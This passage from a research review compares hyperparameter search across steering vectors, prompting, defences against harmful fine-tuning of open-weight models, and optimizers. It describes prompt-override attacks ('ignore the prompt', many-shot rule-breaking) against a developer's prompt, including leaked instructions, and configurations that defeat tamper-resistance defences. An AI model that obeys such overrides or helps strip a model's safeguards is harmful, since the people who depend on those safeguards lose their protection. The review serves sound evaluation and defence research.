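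| How the vector was trained | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, strength fixed at 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Ordinary loss, random strengths | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| RePS, random strengths | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| SimPO-based loss, learned strength, four tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 |
| Prompting, for comparison | 0.698 | 1.075 |

By far the largest gain is between the first two rows, which use the same kind of vector and the same kind of loss. Some of it may come from the hyperparameter search that Wu and colleagues ran for the second row. On the 2B model, RePS scores 0.68 points higher than the first row but only 0.09 points higher than the better-trained baseline in the second, so comparing it with the first row alone would have overstated the gain from the new loss.

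Wu and colleagues gave each combination of loss and method the same hyperparameter search, with 72 runs for the Gemma 2 models and 168 for the larger Gemma 3 models. This makes the comparison between RePS and the ordinary loss fairly convincing on Gemma 2. On Gemma 3 12B, however, RePS led by only 0.011 points, from a single seed.

BiPO, an earlier preference loss, scored 0.199 on the 2B model at layer 10. This result is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues trained BiPO at a strength of 1 and the other two losses with ten strengths from 2 to 20. They say they chose BiPO's strengths to suit it, but training at a fixed strength hurt results so much under the ordinary loss that it could explain part of BiPO's low score.

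Fine-tuning may also have had too little hyperparameter search on the largest models. On Gemma 3 27B, LoReFT with the RePS loss scored 0.436, while the steering vector scored 1.269. Wu and colleagues list no tuned settings for LoReFT at that size because finding good ones would have taken too many runs. They acknowledge that a longer search might help both LoReFT and LoRA.

Prompting outscored RePS vectors on every model above 2B. It scored 1.486 on Gemma 3 12B and 1.547 on Gemma 3 27B, while the vectors scored 1.230 and 1.269. The vectors reached 82 to 83% of the prompt's score on both of these models and at layer 20 of the 9B model, so the gap did not narrow with model size.

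### Searching over prompt wording

Prompt wording is also a hyperparameter that researchers can search over, like steering strength. None of these comparisons describes such a search.

| Comparison | Search for steering | Search for the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* | 14 strengths per concept | One prompt per concept, written by a language model |
| Arad and colleagues | 14 strengths and several feature thresholds | None; copied scores |
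| Wu and colleagues | 72 or 168 training runs per method, then 14 strengths | Copied scores on Gemma 2; answer length chosen to suit prompting on Gemma 3 |
| Bao and colleagues | A grid of training settings | Copied scores on Gemma 2; a new run on Qwen |

Prompting's wins are more convincing because they came without a search over prompt wordings, but the missing search matters more where steering wins. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the four-token vectors of Bao and colleagues scored 1.102 and prompting scored 1.060. If the true scores of five wordings for each concept had a standard deviation of 0.036, choosing the best wording would raise prompting's score by 1.16 standard deviations on average, or 0.042, which would cancel steering's lead. On Gemma 2 2B, where steering led by 0.105, the standard deviation would have to be 0.09. A real search would gain somewhat less, because testing wordings on a handful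 of requests wouldn't reliably identify the best one.

The lead on Qwen also disappeared when Bao and colleagues repeated the test with longer inputs (mathematics prompts of about 1,000 tokens) and measured the capability loss.

| Qwen 2.5 32B | Steering score, long prompts | Mathematics accuracy (%) | General knowledge accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 97.0 | 74.0 |
| Prompting | 1.47 | 93.4 | 63.8 |
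| Vector on four prompt tokens | 1.08 | 79.2 | 59.2 |
| Vector on all tokens | 0.90 | 6.9 | 39.2 |

In this comparison, prompting controlled the model's behavior best and did the least damage. Steering at every token almost destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems, and its score on short, general requests had not shown this.

Prompts and steering vectors can partly replace each other. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) used an algorithm to find a suffix for each of 30 prompts in a German task on Gemma 2 2B, then turned the average change the suffixes made to the activations into a steering vector. The vector worked on 20 of the 30 prompts at a strength of 1 and on 24 at a strength of 2. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained steering methods to imitate what a prompt does to the activations. With this approach, a poorly worded prompt would limit the steering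 method as well as the prompting baseline.

Evaluations of more recent steering methods still need a prompting baseline. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reported that its fully tuned method beat every other activation-based method in all 12 settings tested. With one hyperparameter fixed throughout, it still beat them all in 11 settings, so tuning that hyperparameter explains little of the result. Prompting was still the strongest method on the AxBench task.

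Steering's lower use of computation and memory is a weak reason to leave prompting out of an evaluation. *On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) recommends always starting with a prompting baseline. It estimates that a 400-token prompt adds about 0.24% to the computation for each new token when the whole context is 4,096 tokens long. The increase in memory is larger, with a 100-token prompt adding about 2.5%, compared with 0.02% for a steering vector.

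### When users attack the prompt

A safety developer often wants a model to leave a concept out of its answers, and some users will try to make the model include it anyway. Wu and colleagues tested this by reversing the concept rating, so that answers scored highest when they left the concept out. They placed the developer's prompt before the user's request and, in the attacks, also tried placing it after.

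| Model and test | Prompt before request | Prompt after request | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, no attack | 1.297 | – | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B, no attack | 1.258 | – | 1.031 |
| Gemma 3 12B, user says to ignore the prompt | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B, user says to ignore the prompt | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

Prompting did better without an attack and much worse with one. The tests with and without attacks used different concepts, so scores can be compared only within a row. The prompts failed more often on the larger model. Wu and colleagues think this is because the larger model is more likely to follow instructions, including the attacker's.

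The position of the prompt changed the result of another attack, which fills the context with examples of the model breaking the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, the steering vector did far better than a prompt placed before the request but only about as well as one placed after it. Testing only the first position would have made steering look much better than prompting. However, the model sometimes revealed the developer's instructions in its answer when the prompt came last.

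The vectors that resist attacks best can also do the most damage to other abilities. Bao and colleagues added instructions to users' requests telling the model to avoid the target concept. Prompting was the least robust method against this attack, and vectors applied to every token were the most robust, but the same kind of vectors had nearly eliminated correct answers in mathematics. Reducing their strength to 80% or 50% did not resolve the trade-off. The four-token vectors gave a better balance between robustness and accuracy.

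## Defences against harmful fine-tuning, with settings searched on both sides

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it. Training on harmful examples can remove most of the model's refusals, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. Several defences change the model before release to keep it safe even if others fine-tune it later.

To evaluate a defence against harmful fine-tuning, a tester fine-tunes the defended model as an attacker might, then measures how harmful its answers have become. The tester also has to choose hyperparameters, and a wider search over them makes the defence look worse. Suppose a defence fails in 5% of the possible test configurations. It will pass a single randomly chosen test 95% of the time, but it will pass all of 40 independent ones only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

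### How the defences work

Many of these defences add a term to the loss used in safety training:

defence loss = ordinary safety loss + λ × penalty after a simulated attack

Booster and TAR (tampering attack resistance) add a penalty to the ordinary safety loss, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests and stay useful on harmless ones. The penalty, weighted by a coefficient λ, depends on what simulated harmful fine-tuning achieves. Booster simulates one training step and penalizes how much that step improves the model's fit to harmful answers. TAR simulates a longer run.

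*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defences and sorted them into two strategies. Twelve, including Booster and TAR, try to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. The other three let it succeed but are meant to make the model lose its general abilities, leaving it useless to the attacker. Both strategies prepare the model for a limited attack, such as a small disturbance or a short simulated run, but a real attacker can train differently or for longer.

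### Conclusions that repeat runs overturned

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to withstand the red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break it) that its developers considered. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, along with RepNoise, a defence that pushes the model's activations on harmful content towards random noise. They used the developers' released versions of the defended models and mostly kept to the kinds of fine-tuning that the developers claimed their defences could resist.

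They ran the original tests five times with different seeds. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had reported them correctly. But in several tests, the defended model's worst result of the five was close to the undefended model's. The original RepNoise code kept the training examples in a fixed order, so repeating a test could not have revealed any variation. Li's comparison of training algorithms had the same problem. Using other training software or slightly different settings also made the defences fail more often.

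Averaging hid some failures in the developers' results. Their main result for TAR was an average over 28 tests, 20 of which were variants of the same kind of fine-tuning. Two tests largely defeated the defence but made up only a fourteenth of the average. For example, suppose the defence aims to keep a model's score on four-option questions about dangerous knowledge at 25%, the score from guessing. If the model scores 25% in 26 tests and 60% in the other two, the average is 27.5%. The defence then appears to succeed, even though an attacker could defeat it with the method used in either of those two tests.

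Qi and colleagues also measured a wider range of side effects. The TAR models they tested were meant to lack dangerous biological knowledge but behave normally otherwise. The developers released a second version after finding that biology-related examples had contaminated part of the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harmful-response rate (HEx-PHI) |
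|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 65.7 | 74.4 | 4.3 |
| TAR, first version | 55.7 | 1.5 | 29.9 |
| TAR, second version | 55.0 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

The model could hardly do the school mathematics in GSM8K, often because its answers were nonsense, although its MMLU score alone suggests a moderate capability loss. Both versions also answered general harmful requests more often than the undefended model did, before anyone had fine-tuned them.

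These results cover two defences and particular released models. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such defences may still make attacks harder and that later versions could be stronger.

### A search for every model and test

A benchmark released in February 2026 made the tester's search systematic. It covers 21 open-weight models, some of them defended, and nine kinds of test. Eight of these fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless examples, and the ninth disturbs its internal representations without changing the weights. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the researchers ran 40 trials, or 6,720 in total, using an algorithm that picks new configurations based on earlier results. They did not search settings for the ninth test because each run took seven to eight times as much computation.

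They measured harm with StrongREJECT, in which a judge model decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

harm = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a detailed, persuasive answer scores 1. If a model refuses 10% of requests and its other answers average 4.3 on both ratings, its score is 0.74.

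This formula does not measure whether an answer is correct. Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it stops refusing but also loses the knowledge that would make its answers dangerous. In a search that chose configurations by harm score alone, one defended Llama model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from about 40% to zero. Counting that as a successful attack would make the defence look weaker than it is.

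They therefore kept only those of the 40 trials in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at most 10% from the model's starting level, and chose the one with the highest harm score. Across 48 combinations of model and test, changes in harm and in accuracy had a rank correlation of only −0.39, so neither measure can replace the other.

The limit is a choice, much like the limit on accuracy loss used to pick a steering strength. When the researchers relaxed it to 20%, the harm scores of four models rose by at least 0.1. The limit is also hard to apply precisely, because they measured accuracy on 140 questions. A score of 44% then has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a configuration near the limit may pass or fail by chance.

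### Worst case and average

Within the 10% limit, the search found a configuration that raised the harm score of every model, including the defended ones, above 0.74. Two defences had done better in an earlier round with milder tests, as the next table shows. Triplet trains a model to form similar internal representations of harmful prompts, which is meant to keep it from answering them in detail.

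| Llama 3 8B | Average over harmful tests | Worst test | MMLU-Pro before any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| With Triplet | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| With TAR | – | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Triplet lowered the average by 0.25 but the worst case by only 0.01. An attacker who can try every kind of test will reach the worst case, while the average gives some idea of how many attempts that takes. In the later round, Triplet averaged 0.70 under a separately trained judge, against 0.76 for the undefended model. The stronger tests had probably removed most of Triplet's advantage, though the change of judge may explain part of the drop.

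TAR lowered the worst case in the earlier round, but the defended model had already lost well over half of its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any test. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% rule compares each model with its own starting accuracy, so it does not count this loss. Readers therefore need to see the defended model's starting accuracy next to its harm score.

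The highest of 40 harm scores partly reflects chance. Chance differences between training runs are fair to include, because an attacker can keep the most harmful model. Chance effects from the prompts or the judge may make the worst-case scores slightly too high, but the undefended models were searched the same way, so their scores have the same bias.

### Searching the defences' settings

In the first comparison, the tester had 40 tries, but each defence had only one set of hyperparameters. The defence's developers had often chosen those settings for another model, so the defence might have failed because it was poorly tuned.

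The researchers also searched the settings of two defences, Booster and a simplified version of TAR that simulates one training step instead of the original's 64. They ran 30 trials for each defence, looking for the settings that left the model least harmful after a deliberately weakened test. Both defences improved against this weaker test but not against the strong one. The tuned versions usually reduced the model's capability less than the default ones did.

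Poor tuning therefore explains some of the capability loss. It probably does not explain why these two defences failed against the strong test, although the experiment leaves some doubt. The search covered twelve settings for Booster and nine for the version of TAR, and 30 trials can explore only a small part of that space. The search also rewarded success against one fixed, weak test, so it may have selected settings that suit that test and little else.

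Tuning a defence against the full search would be fairer but would take far more compute. Each of the 30 defended models would need its own 40-trial search, which makes 1,200 fine-tuning runs for one defence, one model and one kind of test. An option that takes less compute is to tune against a few strong tests and then report the result on kinds of test not used in the tuning.

Whether it is fair to test a defence at its default settings depends on the claim. If the claim is about a model that has already been released, the tester should use the model as it is, because the developer cannot retune it once an attacker has a copy. If the claim is that a defence method does not work, the tester should first try tuning the method for the model in question, as a developer would before release.

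Two other defences in the same toolkit show that fixed settings can mislead. SDD, one of the three defences meant to ruin a model under attack, had little effect at its published learning rate, so the researchers raised the rate 40-fold. For CTRL, which rewrites the training data to make the model more robust, they cut training from 50 epochs to 5 because the longer run made the model forget what it knew. Even then, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from about 40% to 8%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without CTRL's rewriting, did similar damage. With only the original model for comparison, the researchers would have attributed to CTRL a loss that came from the data or the training settings.

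Checks on a single test can be misleading too. When the researchers confirmed that their version of Booster worked, Llama 2 7B's harm score after fine-tuning was 0.18 without the defence and 0.03 with it. The relative drop is large, but the test was weak because the undefended score was already low. A reported drop is hard to interpret without the undefended model's score on the same test.

### Model family and size

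The benchmark also compared base models with their post-trained versions, and the two model families gave opposite results. The table shows the average harm score after the harmful tests, as rated by the separately trained judge.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
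| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

Post-training appeared to make Qwen3 models harder to corrupt but Llama 3 models easier to corrupt, so testing only one family would give a misleading picture. The gaps at 8B are small, and the researchers were unsure whether such differences are statistically significant. But the effect has the same direction at every size within each family, and the main judge's scores show the same pattern.

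The parts of the harm score help explain this result. After the tests, the post-trained Qwen3 4B refused 15% of harmful requests, compared with 9% for its base version, and gave slightly less specific and convincing answers. Both versions of Llama 3 8B refused 10%, but the post-trained one gave slightly better answers. Post-training seems to have made Llama better at following instructions, and this skill survived the harmful fine-tuning.

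Very small models can look resistant because their answers are worse. On the main judge's scale, the Qwen3 0.6B base model scored 0.76 and the 8B base model 0.84, although they refused almost equally often (12% and 10%). Models with 32 and 70 billion weights did no better than the 8B ones, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will resist harmful fine-tuning better.

### How long the test runs

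A search over settings can still miss a failure if every test stops too early. Zloczower and colleagues examined this for six of the 15 defences, including Booster, Vaccine and VAA, on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs, and did the same with the undefended models. They saved 21 checkpoints during each run and measured harm on 1,000 prompts and capability on 600 questions.

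In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, but the size of the increase varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The table gives some results at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harm at release | Harm at end | Capability at release | Capability at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
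| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 8B | – | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |

Vaccine failed most clearly, since the attacked model became both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to ruin the model when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data, but the model kept most of its capability. The choice of defence made little difference on Llama 3.1 8B at the same learning rate, where all six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

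One measurement at the end of fine-tuning isn't enough either. For VAA on Qwen3, the harm score peaked at 0.363, then fell to 0.241 as capability dropped to roughly the level of guessing on four-option questions. A tester who looked only at the last checkpoint would have missed the peak, and an attacker could have stopped earlier. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, also measures safety and capability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single figure, the tamper resistance integral.

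The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, where the harm score never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model's capability at release was only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and it fell to 0.378 by the end of the run at the highest learning rate. VAA may have protected the model or left it too weak to give useful answers of any kind. Comparing the defended model with an undefended model of equally low capability would help separate these explanations.

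In this study, Zloczower and colleagues tuned the defences more than the test. They chose the settings of four of the six defences in earlier searches that weighed harm against capability, but varied only the learning rate and the length of training in the test. The defended models still became more harmful, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for the failures in the February benchmark. The capability figures for those four defences may be slightly too high, because the searches used the same 600 questions.

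Each run used a single seed, so small differences between defences mean little. The checkpoints do not show exactly what a shorter attack would achieve, because the learning rate followed a schedule set for the full run. The longest run ended after three passes through the training data, so VAA on Zephyr might have failed if the test had continued.

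## What a fair comparison requires

Researchers who want to compare two methods fairly have to decide what to hold equal. Some use the same settings for both methods. Others try the same number of settings for each, give each the same computing time, or run each with the settings its developers recommend. Which method ranks higher can depend on this choice, even when the data are the same.

### Four rules, two winners

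In an invented case, a baseline and a new method each have one setting, the learning rate. Each model's score is the percentage of unsafe prompts it refuses, and all the models do equally well on ordinary tasks. A baseline run takes one hour, and a run of the new method takes two and a half.

| Learning rate | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 70 | 52 |
| 0.00002 | 74 | 60 |
| 0.00005 | 76 | 66 |
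| 0.0001 | 75 | 80 |
| 0.0002 | 71 | 58 |

The baseline does fairly well across the range. The new method has a higher peak but does much worse everywhere else.

| Rule | Baseline | New method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting (0.00005) | 76 | 66 | Baseline |
| Same number of tries (five each) | 76 | 80 | New method |
| Same computing time (five hours each) | 76 | 69.6 | Baseline |
| Developers' recommendations (0.00001 and 0.0001) | 70 | 80 | New method |

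Five hours is enough for five runs of the baseline but only two of the new method. To get 69.6, we take the better score in each of the ten possible pairs of learning rates and average them.

Which method wins can also depend on the settings used under a single comparison rule. At a shared learning rate of 0.0001, the new method would win by 5 points. If both methods get the same number of random tries, the baseline is ahead on average for up to three tries (75.5 against 73.8), and the new method is ahead from four tries on (77.2 against 75.8).

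Using the developers' recommended settings for each method shows what a user gets by following the instructions. But the developers of a new method have usually just tuned it on current models, while the baseline's recommended settings may come from an older model. Published results obtained this way are also hard to compare. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the experiments for SafeLoRA and a similar method, SaLoRA, fine-tuned different layers with different ranks, learning rates and numbers of epochs, and used different harmful questions and judges.

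Giving each method equal computing time accounts for some methods being slower. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark for training algorithms, recommends equal computing budgets, particularly when the methods have different numbers of hyperparameters. But running time also depends on the hardware and on how well optimized the code is, which puts a new method at a disadvantage.

Giving each method the same number of tries avoids that problem, but the result still depends on the ranges searched. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) tried 100 configurations from each of two search ranges for the same algorithm. Both ranges looked reasonable beforehand, but the narrower one gave much better results on every task.

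The range of settings searched can change a comparison's conclusion. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) repeated a well-known comparison of optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes in the weights. When only the learning rate was tuned, the popular optimizer Adam did worse than simpler ones at classifying images. When ε, a small constant in Adam's formula that most people don't tune, was tuned as well, Adam did equally well. The first result looked statistically significant, but a significance test does not account for the choice of which settings to search.

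For most safety comparisons, the best main rule seems to be to give each method the same number of hyperparameter trials, within published ranges, and to report the computing time. Readers who care more about speed can then redo the comparison.

### Ease of tuning as part of a method's merit

In the example, a user who can do only two runs should choose the baseline. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) argue in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* that a benchmark should take such limits into account. They consider an optimizer incomplete without a probability distribution from which users can draw its settings, and say its designers should publish one. They score each optimizer by its expected best result after a given number of random draws, using the formula of Dodge and colleagues.

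The tests covered nine small tasks with images, text and other data. With budgets of up to 16 tries, tuning only Adam's learning rate gave better average results on the classification tasks than tuning all four of its settings. Variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest kind of optimizer, started about 20% behind Adam with a tuned learning rate and were still about 10% behind at larger budgets. SGD reached the best result on some tasks, but it needed more tuning to get there.

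Ease of tuning has no value by itself. As Teja S and colleagues note, an optimizer that gives the same poor result at every setting is very easy to tune. Ease of tuning also matters less to a developer who tunes a model once and then serves it to millions of people. The best score after a long search is more useful to that developer.

Teja S and colleagues also had to tune their distributions. They first searched widely on the benchmark tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result and fitted the distributions to those. They did not count this work in the search budget because others can reuse the distributions. That is reasonable for later users, but the scores may be too optimistic for tasks unlike the nine in the benchmark.

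### The case for fixed settings

Comparing six methods on four models takes 24 runs with one configuration per method and model, and 480 runs with 20. Fixed settings therefore save much computing time. They are also easy to reproduce, and nobody can favour a method by searching longer for its best settings.

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, provide some evidence that fixed settings can be good enough. They tested 11 methods for making image generators safer by checking whether the generators stayed safe after being fine-tuned on harmless pictures. The main experiments used one learning rate, 0.0001, and one seed. To check the choice of learning rate, they varied it from 0.000001 to 0.0001 for a few representative methods. Higher rates damaged safety more, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. They describe this range as one order of magnitude, but it is two, which makes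 the result stronger.

The learning rate in this check, like the tester's search in the evaluations of defences, was part of the test rather than the safety methods. The check therefore supports ranking these methods with one test setting, but it doesn't show that the methods themselves were equally well tuned.

The order was also less stable when the type of fine-tuning changed. In the table, a higher robustness score means that fine-tuning did less damage to safety.

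| Method | Full fine-tuning | Rank of 11 | LoRA | Rank of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 2 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 2 | 0.819 | 7 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 3 (tied) | 1.000 | 1 |
| Scissorhands | 0.477 | 8 | 0.960 | 3 |

The LoRA runs also lasted only 1 to 3 epochs, compared with 10 to 20 for the others, so the type of fine-tuning may not be the only cause.

Fixed settings are defensible when a pilot has shown that the ranking of the methods does not depend on them. The pilot has to vary the settings that matter for the methods being compared, such as the learning rate for PiSSA and plain LoRA. Lee and colleagues found that these two methods switched rank within a narrow range of learning rates, although their best scores were nearly equal.

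### Optimizers that seemed twice as fast

Research on optimizers for pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, shows how much a shared default can mislead. The standard optimizer is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Developers of newer optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

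Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They defined the speed-up as

speed-up = data AdamW needs to reach a given loss / data the other optimizer needs

Many earlier studies trained AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in this recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. This speedup is as large as the gains developers had claimed for many new optimizers.

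They then tuned every optimizer in the same way. They started each one from settings close to those its developers had published, tried a grid of values for one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change lowered it that much. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. For the largest models, the best was about 1.1 times as fast.

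Using the same settings for every optimizer would have been unfair here, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Small departures from an optimizer's best learning rate could also reverse the optimizers' ranking. Stopping early could reverse it too, because the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed late in training.

It is less certain that the advantage shrinks in larger models. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found speed-ups of nearly 1.4 times for three of the new optimizers at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they adjusted the settings for model size incorrectly, the speed-up disappeared quickly as models grew. They also calculated that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computing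 time, so a slightly poor setting can hide a large gain.

At 1.2 billion weights, Wen and colleagues predicted each optimizer's best settings from smaller models, and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, the baseline. If the predictions were worse for the new optimizers, the baseline was better tuned than they were at the largest size, whereas usually it is tuned less well. The two studies also used different training data, so this explanation remains uncertain. Neither study found a twofold speed-up.

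### Measuring sensitivity

When a method has one setting, researchers can show how sensitive the method is by plotting its score against that setting. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a flat curve means most values work, while a sharp peak means users will struggle to find a good one. These plots become hard to read when there are several settings and tasks.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a single number:

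sensitivity = average score when tuned for each task − average score of the best single configuration

The first term allows a different configuration for each task, while the second requires one configuration for all tasks. The difference between them is what a user loses by not tuning for each task.

Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and six modified versions of it. All seven learned to move simulated bodies such as an ant and a swimmer. They tried 625 configurations of each algorithm on five tasks, with 200 runs of each configuration on each task, about 4.4 million runs in total. To make the tasks comparable, they rescaled each task's scores so that the 5th percentile became 0 and the 95th became 1.

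Some developers had recommended these modifications to make PPO easier to tune. None of the six clearly improved performance while also reducing sensitivity. Three improved the tuned score but also increased sensitivity, and for two of these, sensitivity rose by more than the score did.

The same measure works for safety methods if model sizes take the place of tasks. The scores below are again invented.

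| Learning rate | A, 1B | A, 8B | A, 30B | B, 1B | B, 8B | B, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 72 | 80 | 50 | 66 | 84 |
| Medium | 70 | 78 | 74 | 64 | 82 | 70 |
| High | 66 | 70 | 60 | 74 | 68 | 52 |

With the learning rate tuned at each size, method A averages (70 + 78 + 80)/3 = 76 and method B averages (74 + 82 + 84)/3 = 80. The best single learning rate for both methods is the medium one, which gives averages of 74 for A and 72 for B. The sensitivity is therefore 2 points for A and 8 for B. Method B is better for a developer who tunes at every size, while A is better for one who tunes once and reuses the result.

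The score with a single configuration equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity. So if a modification raises sensitivity more than it raises the tuned score, people who do not retune will get lower scores with it.

Readers can calculate the measure themselves when researchers publish the whole grid. Lee and colleagues published accuracies for 12 learning rates at three batch sizes on a small Gemma model. If we treat each batch size as a task, the sensitivity is about 0.85 points for both plain LoRA and PiSSA. By this measure, PiSSA is no harder to tune than plain LoRA, although it needs lower learning rates.

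The measure has some weaknesses. It depends on which tasks or model sizes a researcher includes, and adding easy ones makes a method look less sensitive. It also does not show whether one setting needs tuning or several do, so Adkins and colleagues count how many settings a user must tune to reach 95% of the best performance. Finally, chance inflates the measure, because taking a separate maximum for each task leaves more room for lucky scores than taking one maximum over the averages. Even a method whose settings make no difference will therefore appear somewhat sensitive when each configuration has only one run.

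### Reusing settings across model sizes

Searching on a small model and reusing the result on a large one would make a fair comparison much cheaper. In pretraining, researchers know fairly well how to do this. The width of a model is the number of values in each layer's activation, and each output of a hidden layer is a sum over n inputs, where n is the width:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

With an optimizer such as Adam, one training step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. If these changes line up with the inputs, the output of a layer of width n changes by about n × η. Making the layer four times as wide would make this change four times as large, and dividing the learning rate by four cancels the increase.

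A set of rules called maximal update parametrization, or μP, extends this reasoning to the other parts of the network. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes researchers who tuned the settings of a model with 40 million weights and reused them on one with 6.7 billion. The search took 7% of the computing needed to pretrain the large model. The best batch size and training length may not carry over.

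μP seems to work better than its theory explains. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that the theory's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training, and that weight decay is mainly responsible for learning rate transfer after that. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that μP makes to an ordinary model. Nearly all the benefit came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

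Kalra and Barkeshli also suggest three ways to judge whether a setting carries over well:

- how accurately a simple formula predicts the loss at different widths and learning rates
- whether a small error in the learning rate does more or less damage as the model grows
- how much final performance the scheme gives up

Making the loss more predictable can conflict with making training less sensitive to errors in the learning rate. In one set of experiments, weight decay made the loss more predictable, but it also made those errors more harmful when the amount of training data grew in proportion to the model.

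Safety researchers should be careful about relying on these results, because they come from pretraining randomly initialized models that are scaled copies of each other. Fine-tuning starts from models that are already trained, which may differ in depth, training data and safety training as well as width.

*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) provides some theory for fine-tuning with LoRA. It found that as the rank increases, the best learning rate either stays about the same or falls in inverse proportion to the rank, depending on the starting values of the added matrices and the scaling factor. It also identified a setup in which a learning rate tuned with LoRA works for full fine-tuning. Without such a setup, using the same rate for both, as Li did in the comparison of eight training algorithms, is a guess.

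Reusing a steering strength across model sizes looks less promising, since the strengths that Goyal and Daumé chose for two sizes of Llama differed fourfold. A strength expressed as a fraction of the typical activation length might carry over better, but this still needs testing.

A short check on the large model can catch most cases where a reused value fails. The researcher tests the reused value along with one lower and one higher value, for example one third of the learning rate and three times it. If the reused value does best, it is probably close enough. If not, the search should continue toward whichever value did best. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the learning rate needs this check most, because its best value changed with model size or the amount of data for all ten optimizers they listed, while many other settings could stay the same.

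### A procedure

The following steps suit a comparison of two fine-tuning methods. For steering, the layer and strength take the place of the learning rate.

1. Fix the ranges and the number of tries before the first run. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) argues that choosing ranges is more principled than choosing single values, because it makes the researcher's assumptions visible and lets others extend the search. The plan should also say what happens if the best value lies at the edge of a range. A sensible rule is to extend the range for whichever method needs it and to report the extra runs.

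2. Search the baseline with the same number of tries. If the baseline is a prompt, try different wordings.

3. Choose each method's configuration on validation prompts, and report its score on test prompts.

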